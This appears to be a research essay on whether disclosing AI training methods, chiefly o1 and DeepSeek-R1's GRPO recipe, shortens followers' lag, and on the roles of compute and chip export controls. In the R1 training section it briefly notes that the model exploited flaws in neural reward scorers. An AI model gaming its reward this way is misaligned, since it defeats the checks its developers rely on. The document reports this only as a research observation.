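The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, followers had far more money and motivation to catch up with GPT-4 than they'd had with GPT-3. Without the secrecy, they might have caught up even faster. DeepMind also passed GPT-3 privately within seven months, and outsiders don't know when any rival privately passed GPT-4.

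Followers may also have learned a lot without OpenAI's help. Jared Kaplan, who is listed first on the scaling-laws paper, and Tom Brown, who is listed first on the GPT-3 paper, were among the founders of Anthropic, the company that ended GPT-4's lead. They brought experience that no paper contains, and the need for such experience is the second obstacle on Cottier's list.

Cost is a better explanation for the early part of GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 took an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and few companies could have assembled that much in 2023. Open-weight developers did not reach that scale until the summer of 2024. By then followers no longer needed it, since DeepSeek had roughly matched GPT-4 that May with about a twentieth of the compute.

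The third explanation is that the whole frontier was moving slowly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, scored only about four points higher on the ECI. That is roughly three points a year, compared with about 14 a year since September 2024. This explanation is partly circular, because the frontier moves only when a model beats the leader. But OpenAI, which knew how GPT-4 was made and already had the necessary computers, did not release a higher-scoring model during those 352 days either. Rivals' ignorance of OpenAI's methods cannot explain this, although OpenAI may have held back a better model.

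Leading developers also released models much less often then, every 213 days on average compared with every 51 days recently, according to Cloutier and colleagues. GPT-4's lead lasted about 1.7 release intervals, while a typical recent lead of seven weeks lasts about one. Measured this way, GPT-4's lead was less than twice as long as a typical recent one, rather than seven times as long. Slow releases may have resulted from high costs, so the two explanations overlap. Together they leave less of the lead for secrecy to explain, but they don't rule out that secrecy delayed rivals by several months.

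## How followers responded to the first reasoning models

OpenAI again withheld its method when it announced o1 in September 2024, yet two Chinese companies matched the first public version in just over four months. They had to work out the training themselves, though DeepSeek had published one of the main components seven months before the announcement. In January 2025 DeepSeek described a full method, and other developers were using it within weeks, but the lag did not shrink any further.

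### What OpenAI showed

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, and published scores for the full o1, which it did not release until December. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and o1 77.3%. On AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6%, about 30 points below o1. Rivals therefore knew in September that the method could produce a much stronger model than the one they could try.

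In OpenAI's charts, AIME accuracy rose as the compute for training or for thinking multiplied. Thinking for longer is different from answering many times and picking the most common answer, which DeepSeek later tried with GPT-4o. Using 64 attempts per question raised the model's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. In one long chain of thought, a model can build on its earlier work and go back when it notices a mistake, which separate attempts don't allow.

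Users saw only o1's own summary of its reasoning. OpenAI published o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems, so rivals had a few examples of what a successful model should produce. But they did not know whether OpenAI had rewarded each step or only the final answer, or whether training had involved a search through alternative solutions. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) was still offering a roadmap for reproducing o1.

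DeepSeek tried both step-by-step rewards and tree search, but dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step of reasoning, and harder to judge automatically whether a step was right. Tree search had worked for board games, but a text can continue in an enormous number of ways. When the researchers limited the search to keep it manageable, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions.

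### The method DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's final method was simpler. The company began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check: mathematics problems, programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. DeepSeek rewarded the model for right answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers. It did not use a second neural network as a judge for these questions, because the model would have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

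Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares the model's 16 answers to each question. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers. If a share p of the answers is right, and only correctness counts, each right answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). A single right answer among 16 gets about +3.9, compared with +1.7 when four are right, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

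The algorithm then adjusts the model to increase

J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer i, divided by the probability before the adjustment. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit, so making a right answer more likely beyond the upper limit brings no benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for moving.

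*DeepSeek-R1* gives a β of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference version with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over a long run. They set ε to 10 for R1, which let a right answer become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. They found that a lower limit could stop the model from learning from many of its tokens.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, uses a second model that GRPO does not need. This model predicts how a half-finished answer will turn out, which is difficult if the main model may later revise its reasoning. With its usual settings, PPO did much worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, but it nearly caught up after careful tuning.

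R1-Zero learned from this training to write longer answers and check its own work, without seeing examples of either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. So for R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows general requests.

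| Model or stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 62.1% |
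| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The four training stages made R1 far more useful than R1-Zero in general, but barely better at mathematics. In the last stage, DeepSeek used neural networks to score helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit flaws in their scoring. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that such rewards work only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

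### Who followed, and when

| Model | Developer | Release | Time since o1-preview | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | Under 80 days | Open |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | About 3 months | Closed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Open |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 2025 (paper on 22 January) | About 130 days | Closed |
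| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | About 5 months | Closed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | About 5 months | Closed |

Followers' first reasoning models did not always match o1-preview. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 50.0% on AIME in DeepSeek's tests, above o1-preview's 44.6%, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, almost 19 points below o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher than o1-preview on AIME and less than two points lower on GPQA Diamond, so 130 days is a reasonable estimate of how long DeepSeek took to catch up.

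R1 was also close to the version of o1 that OpenAI had released 34 days earlier, on 17 December. It scored 79.8% on AIME to o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond to o1's 75.7%. The gap was wider on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had caught up in reasoning but its base model had less factual knowledge. On the composite score that SemiAnalysis used, DeepSeek matched o1-preview only with an updated R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

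### Work that began before the announcement

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues) introduced the GRPO algorithm in February 2024. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Nine of the paper's eleven authors were later core contributors to R1. DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm, and a team that knew how to use it, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

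DeepSeek did not yet have the whole method in 2024. Its gain of five points on MATH was small compared with R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME. The team still scored answers with a trained reward model, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, and the model it was training was probably too small. DeepSeek began its work on R1 with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve. Reinforcement learning started to work well only on models with at least 32 billion parameters.

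It's unclear whether DeepSeek had seen this success before September 2024. The R1 paper describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. One sentence in the paper could mean that DeepSeek ran this experiment before o1 came out, or only that the base model was older than o1. The second reading fits the experiment's stated purpose, which was to use a base model that could not have learned from the output of reasoning models.

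DeepSeek probably did the decisive training after the announcement. It released DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, only in December 2024. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 then took about 278 hours on 512 chips, just under 12 days. A company that already had the algorithm and a strong base model could have begun in September and finished within 130 days.

Alibaba must have started on reasoning models early or worked very fast, because by November 2024 it already had one about as good as DeepSeek's recipe produced at the same size. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% on AIME and 54.5% on GPQA Diamond. When DeepSeek tested its recipe on an Alibaba base model that also had 32 billion parameters, the result scored 47.0% and 55.0%.

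Moonshot also reached its result independently, since its paper appeared two days after DeepSeek's R1, too soon to have copied it. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported matching o1 without tree search, step-by-step rewards or the second model that PPO needs. The team judged that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results, so they did not regard the method as common knowledge. Moonshot and DeepSeek nevertheless arrived at similar, simple designs within months of learning that OpenAI had succeeded.

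### Whether news of success is enough

A rival's success may speed up imitation even if the rival explains nothing. Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put more effort into a breakthrough once another laboratory has shown it is possible. Ho's examples are the reasoning models that followed o1 and the near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

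A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2. The team knew the general design of DeepMind's network but not its exact architecture or how it was trained. DeepMind published those details on the same day the team's paper came out. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring 80.3% on one measure compared with 90.2%.

Both cases suggest that experienced teams can rebuild a result from an outline in well under a year. Neither isolates the effect of knowing only that the result had been achieved. The academics had an outline of AlphaFold 2, and o1's followers knew that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. The followers were also well prepared. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and David Baker's laboratory, which led the work on RoseTTAFold, had been studying protein structure for decades.

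Reasoning models were also cheap to try. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That includes R1-Zero but not the base model. A follower with a strong base model could therefore attempt a reasoning model for a tiny fraction of what a model like GPT-4 cost. This may explain much of why rivals needed 12 months to beat GPT-4 but only about four to match o1-preview, since news of an advance would have had little effect on a follower that could not afford to act on it.

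Some rivals may have learned faster than their release dates suggest. Ho heard a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, though it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet only five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, a capable team needed only an outline to reproduce the method. But OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so even Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

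The o1 announcement probably led followers to produce their models sooner, by showing that a large effort would succeed. Ben Cottier estimated the size of this effect for GPT-3, but nobody has done so for o1. The evidence from DeepSeek suggests that the announcement redirected or enlarged an existing project.

### Who adopted the R1 recipe

Researchers began reproducing R1 almost at once. TinyZero, a minimal reproduction of R1-Zero, appeared before the end of January 2025. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a paper on reasoning over long documents, cites both TinyZero and DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR has only 1.5 billion parameters, but its developers reported that it surpassed o1-preview in mathematics. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Powers Reasoning Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists other open projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and the complete training system DAPO.

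Some of these projects used R1's answers as well as the recipe. DeepScaleR's developers started from the smallest of six models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on those answers and released with R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone. For developers of small models, R1 itself was more useful than the description of how to make it. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* adds that users can see R1's reasoning steps but not o1's, so anyone could collect examples from R1 to train on.

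The recipe also spread to software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because testing each attempt took too long. In SWE-RL, researchers at Meta avoided this delay by comparing the model's proposed fix with the one a programmer had made. Trained using GRPO with this comparison as the reward, their model solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model.

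Other researchers changed the GRPO algorithm. *Harder Is Better* (2026) describes two common changes. One removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The other weights every token equally in the average, so tokens in long answers no longer count for less than those in short ones. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools for mathematics, also drops the penalty and, following DAPO, raises the limit on how much more likely a token can become. Variants of GRPO were still a research topic in July 2026, when *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compared three of them.

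The higher limit is a small example of how incomplete disclosure can make readers repeat work. DeepSeek had already found that a high limit helped, but it apparently did not give the value until it published a longer account. The account appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *DeepSeek responds for the first time to the questioning of OpenAI* (2025). By then, DAPO's developers had found a similar improvement themselves. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's team clarified technical details in response to reviewers. In the longer account, DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model's web data may have included text written by OpenAI's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

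Much less is known about whether the leaders adopted DeepSeek's method, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish too little about their training for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Google had released reasoning models before DeepSeek published the method, so they needed it less than most, but they could still have learned from it, especially since R1's weights were public.

### Open release and the lag after R1

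R1's success also led several Chinese developers to follow DeepSeek in publishing their models' weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as one of its reasons, though Ho is unsure whether Baidu has since gone back to closed models. Alibaba, however, has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while opening most of the others, and Meta moved from open to closed models.

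Such decisions can change the measured lag without any change in technical ability. If a company with a strong closed model starts publishing its weights, open-weight models look closer to the frontier. Meta's switch would have made them look further behind if Muse Spark had been better than the best open-weight models.

Neither the recipe nor the new open releases shortened the lag for long. The lag has grown on Ihle's benchmarks since R1's release, and Epoch AI's averages barely changed between October 2025 and May 2026.

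DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini on the ECI in 4.3 months without a published method to follow. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek had published its own method, but no Chinese model had passed o3 by December 2025, eight months after its release. Knowing how to train a reasoning model was evidently not enough to keep up with the next one, because further gains in accuracy required multiplying the compute, as OpenAI's original charts had shown.

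## Comparing the lag before and after each disclosure

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of whether the lag changed after a scaling disclosure. Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models, which runs from January 2025 to October 2026, includes several estimates of the lag but no comparison of the periods before and after a publication. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) measure how financial markets responded to particular model releases, rather than how the lag changed. In a rough test using Epoch AI's capability scores, the lag grew after both the o1 announcement and the DeepSeek-R1 paper, but it grew by about as much around dates without a comparable disclosure.

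### The closest published study

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied how developers catch up with each other on LM Arena, a website that rates models by which of two answers people prefer. Their data cover 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They related a developer's improvement in a category, when it released a new model, to its earlier gap behind the best rival:

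improvement = β × gap + developer term + quarter term + remainder.

The developer term is how much a developer usually improves in that category, and the quarter term is how much all developers improved in it during the same three months. The estimate of β is 0.48, so a developer that trails by 10 more points tends to improve by 4.8 more points. The coefficient was positive for ten of the twelve developers that had released enough models to analyse.

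Lower-ranked models also moved closer to the leader between July 2024 and September 2026. The 10th-ranked model's gap shrank by 53%, and the 50th-ranked model's by 66%. Both o1 and R1 came out in that period, but the study doesn't test their effects. Its regression would probably miss them, because the quarter term absorbs anything that helps all developers at once, as a freely available paper might. Raman and colleagues also caution that causes are hard to identify because competition and model development change together.

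### What a test needs

A before-and-after test needs a dated event and a lag series that runs long enough before and after it. It also needs a comparison group that the event could not have affected, because developers' chips, money and staff change in the same months as their knowledge. Dummy dates, when nothing relevant happened, are needed to show how often chance or an existing trend changes the lag by the same amount.

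Checking the period before an event also matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the difference between open and closed releases at five-year maturities is already statistically significant 13 days before the release. Either investors had advance news or the difference arose by chance.

*TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, shows how to test for chance more thoroughly. To find out whether one measure of capability had suddenly begun to grow faster, the researchers fitted separate trend lines before and after each possible date and picked the date that improved the fit most. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series, each with a single steady trend and similar random scatter. If a break is real, it should improve the fit more than the best break found in nearly all of the artificial series. They found a clear break in December 2025, when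 the measure's doubling time fell from 14 months to three.

The lag series is too short for such a search. The public ECI series starts in 2023, so it has no data on the lag before the scaling laws, GPT-3 or Chinchilla were published. The next table shows how long open-weight models took to match or beat each level that the frontier reached from March 2023 to February 2026, using Epoch AI's scores of September 2026.

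| Open-weight model | Release | Frontier models it was first to match | Wait, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 16.3, 4.8, 3.4, 2.3 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2, 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3, o3-pro | 9.4, 7.6 |
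| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 8.0, 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.9, 7.1, 5.3 |

The 15 waits in the table ended with just seven open-weight releases. A single early or late release could change up to four waits at once, so the series holds much less information than 15 independent measurements would.

### The lag around GPT-4, o1 and R1

A publication can only speed up later work, so the test compares how long followers took to match the levels that leading models reached in the year before a disclosure with how long they took to match the levels reached in the year after.

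| Disclosure | Average wait, year before | Average wait, year after | Method revealed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, March 2023 | No data | 10.5 months | Almost none | More investment after ChatGPT; a frontier that hardly moved for a year |
| o1 announcement, September 2024 | 4.1 months | 6.7 months | An outline | A much faster frontier; DeepSeek's stronger base model; the R1 paper four months later |
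| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.6 months | 7.1 months | Algorithm, reward rules and training stages, plus the weights | More Chinese open-weight developers; rising demand for chips |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax among the Chinese companies that broadened open-weight competition after R1. It also reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. More competitors should shorten the open-weight lag, while more chips could help either the leaders or the followers, depending on who buys them.

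The lag rose by about two and a half months after o1 and by about the same amount after R1. If detailed recipes mattered most, it should have fallen more after R1 than after o1. The threshold counts on 17 separate benchmarks fit the recipe explanation even less well. By that measure, the lag was shortest four months after the o1 announcement, which revealed little, and grew after the much more detailed R1 paper. The R1 paper may still have helped followers, since the lag might have grown further without it.

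The same calculation for four dummy dates shows how little these changes mean:

| Dummy date | Average wait, year before | Average wait, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | 10.5 months | 4.6 months | −5.9 |
| 1 June 2024 | 3.5 months | 6.1 months | +2.6 |
| 1 December 2024 | 4.1 months | 7.1 months | +3.0 |
| 1 March 2025 | 4.6 months | 6.9 months | +2.3 |

The last three dates show about the same increase as the real disclosures. They are not independent checks, because their windows overlap with one another and with those of o1 and R1. Waits were generally longer for levels reached in 2025 than for those reached in 2024, and the comparison at any date near the boundary reflects that difference. The largest change is the fall at 1 March 2024, which occurs only because GPT-4's long wait is in the earlier window. A publication could have shortened the lag by two or three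 months without a recognisable effect on these data.

The test also has no comparison group, because every developer can read the same papers.

### How a faster frontier shortens the lag

A lag in months is roughly the score gap divided by the frontier's speed:

lag ≈ score gap / points per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower 8 points behind therefore trails by about 7 months at the newer rate and 16 months at the older one.

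The lag can thus halve without followers closing any of the gap in points. Suppose a follower stays 8 points behind while both sides speed up from 6 to 14 points a year on the same day. Its lag is 16 months on that day, 12 months three months later, and 7 months after seven months. A paper published that day would seem to have helped followers in particular, although both sides had gained equally. A publication that adds the same number of points to both sides' yearly progress therefore shortens the lag, while one that saves both sides the same number of months does not.

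Open-weight developers matched o3 faster than they matched GPT-4, but they were further behind the frontier in points when they did. They needed 16.3 months to match GPT-4, during which the frontier rose by 3.8 points. They needed 9.4 months to match o3, during which the frontier rose by 8.0 points.

The speed-up also makes it hard to judge the effect of the o1 announcement, because the frontier started to move faster at about the same time as followers got their first outline of the method. It's uncertain exactly when the speed-up began. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searched past capability scores for a break and placed it in April 2024, five months before the announcement. Progress was 1.95 times as fast after that date, just short of the paper's threshold for an acceleration, which was a twofold increase.

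### How one release moves the result

If DeepSeek had released R1 three months later, its lag behind o1-mini would have been 7.3 months instead of 4.3. The lag would have been 6.3 months if DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which also scored above o1-mini, had still come out on time. Either figure would have removed most of the dip around January 2025, even though DeepSeek would have known just as much about training reasoning models. A failed training run or longer testing could easily cause such a delay.

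Small errors in the scores can have similar effects. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.97 and GPT-4o scored 128.80, and the 90% interval for Llama's score is about six points wide. If Llama had scored 0.2 points lower, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o would have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. The wait would have been 4.2 months instead of 2.3, and the average for the year before o1 would have risen by about half a month.

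### Which way the lag has moved since 2025

Several other series show the gap shrinking, so even the direction of the change after R1 is disputed. For example, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates from METR's time horizons that open models were about 4.4 months behind in September 2026 but improving faster. The length of tasks they could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

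| Series | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 separate benchmarks | Lag in months | Growing since January 2025 |
| ECI waits | Lag in months | Up from 4.6 to 7.1 for levels reached in the years before and after R1 |
| Epoch AI averages | Lag in months | From 3 to 4, by different methods |
| Dborin, 18 measures | Lag in months | Flat, at just under 5 |
| yaroslavvb, one index | Lag in months | Down from 9.8 to between 2 and 3.5 |
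| Cloutier and colleagues | Wait to match an era's first model | Down from 8.5 to 4.8 months |
| Mozilla | Growth in time horizons | Open models improving faster |
| Raman and colleagues | Gap in LM Arena points | Down by 53–66% since July 2024 |

If Mozilla's growth rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. At the closed models' pace, a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models in general at about four months, and at that pace closed models would be improving almost as fast as open ones.

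The choice of index can reverse a forecast even when the same person analyses both. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the Chinese models were 2.9 months behind and on course to take the lead in late 2027. On the ECI, they were 6.1 months behind and on course never to catch up. scaling01 trusts the ECI more as a measure of general capability, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the other index and its weights don't reflect how difficult each test is.

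On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. This change began at least seven months after the R1 paper, and scaling01 offers several explanations unrelated to the paper. The index tests visible skills that developers can train for directly. The comparison is also based on the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which may have had a lucky period.

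The falling series are weaker evidence than they look. The decline in yaroslavvb's series depends on the choice of tests, and the decline Cloutier and colleagues found depends on the choice of target models. The LM Arena result is harder to dismiss, but it measures the gap in rating points rather than months. If the leaders' ratings also rose more slowly over the period, a smaller gap could still take as many months to close. The evidence therefore better supports a flat or slowly growing lag since January 2025, at least for open-weight models.

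### What a stronger design looks like

In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) could measure the effect of disclosure much more reliably because a law had changed when patent applications were disclosed. The American patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under a 1999 law, it began publishing applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. In the journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

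Europe provided the comparison group. Many inventors apply for a patent on the same invention in both places, and the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months since 1977. Hegde and colleagues collected 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European twin. They estimated the effect of the law as

(US after − US before) − (Europe after − Europe before).

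Both twins describe the same invention, so comparing them cancels out differences in quality or subject between inventions. It also cancels out anything that affected American and European patents equally, such as a boom in one technology.

After the law took effect, other inventors' patents cited the American patents 14.7% more often over ten years. The average delay before those citations arrived fell by 25–29%. Very similar patents became less alike, which suggests inventors wasted less effort duplicating each other's work. Related but more distant patents became more alike, as one would expect if inventors built on what they read. Companies in fields where patents had taken longest to appear raised their research spending the most.

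The researchers had enough data to check other explanations. They ran a dummy test on patents from before the law and found no sign that an earlier development had caused the results. They also left out applications filed in the year before the change, in case inventors had anticipated it, and found similar results. The law contained other reforms, but the one that changed how the office re-examines patents affected fewer than 0.5% of applications a year.

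The design assumes that American inventors don't easily learn about inventions from European publications. If they do, the study underestimates the effect of publication. The estimated effect was larger in a comparison with Japanese twin applications, which are harder for Americans to read, and this supports that reading. Applicants could also keep an invention secret by giving up foreign protection, but only about 8% did.

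The patent results make it plausible that publishing an AI method helps others build on it sooner. They do not show that followers gain more than leaders, because both can read a patent. To test this in AI, researchers would need something like a law that forced laboratories to publish their methods earlier, or a laboratory that gave a paper to some developers months before others. But AI laboratories choose what to publish and when. They often publish a paper on the day they release a new model, and everyone can read it at the same time. There have also been only a handful of major disclosures, compared with hundreds of thousands of patents.

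Comparing the lag across subjects might be a partial substitute. R1's training method works best where a program can check the answers, so it should have shortened the lag more in mathematics and coding than in creative writing. LM Arena's ratings cover all three from March 2024, six months before the o1 announcement and ten before the R1 paper. But the leaders were also using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so the lag might not shrink even if followers benefited greatly.

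## Chip access and export controls as a rival explanation

If a follower learns a method from a paper but can't get the chips to use it, the lag stays the same and the paper looks useless. A recent paper may also get the credit when the lag shrinks only because the follower got more chips. Any before-and-after comparison has this problem, because most of the strongest open-weight developers are now Chinese, and the US government changed its rules on selling chips to China within a year of four of the six disclosures.

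### Unequal budgets

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a leader with ten times the budget can test far more ideas as well as train bigger models. In principle, a detailed paper helps the poorer company more, because the experiments it replaces would have used a larger share of that company's budget.

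Chinese companies may be short of money as well as chips. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan blamed their lack of compute on both export controls and limited capital, especially among startups. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the bans on advanced chips were. To the extent that Chan is right, Chinese developers would trail in compute even without controls.

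The largest data centres give another measure of the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a site that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the servers could draw, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C performs about 76% as well as Nvidia's H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

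Horinger is one of China's largest sites, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. They estimate Huawei's total 910C sales at 907,000 by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than 1.1 million H100s.

These figures don't show how much compute Chinese AI companies have, because those companies also use Nvidia chips, in China and abroad. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing performance. Nobody has a monthly series of Chinese compute to compare with the lag.

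### The chip rules beside the disclosures

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls on AI chips in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls restricted China's ability to buy or make high-end chips. Nvidia had already disclosed in August that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to China, as *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) notes. It then offered Chinese customers weaker versions, the A800 and H800, until the US government barred those too in October 2023.

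The 2023 rule also required sellers anywhere in the world to get a licence before supplying controlled chips to companies headquartered in certain countries, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that this requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

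The rules have changed direction several times since 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for chip sales to many more countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, another weakened chip Nvidia made for China, but it later let sales resume. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in place of a policy of refusing nearly all applications for certain chips. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

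| Date | Change in the US rules | Nearest disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls; A100 and H100 barred | Chinchilla, 6 months earlier; GPT-4 report, 5 months later |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 barred | GPT-4 report, 7 months earlier |
| December 2024 | Loopholes closed; tighter limits on chipmaking tools | o1, under 3 months earlier; DeepSeek-R1, under 2 months later |
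| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule published, then withdrawn in May | DeepSeek-R1, 5 days later |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20; sales later resumed | DeepSeek-R1, 3 months earlier |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | DeepSeek-R1, 12 months earlier |
| November 2026 | Licence required for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | None since DeepSeek-R1 |

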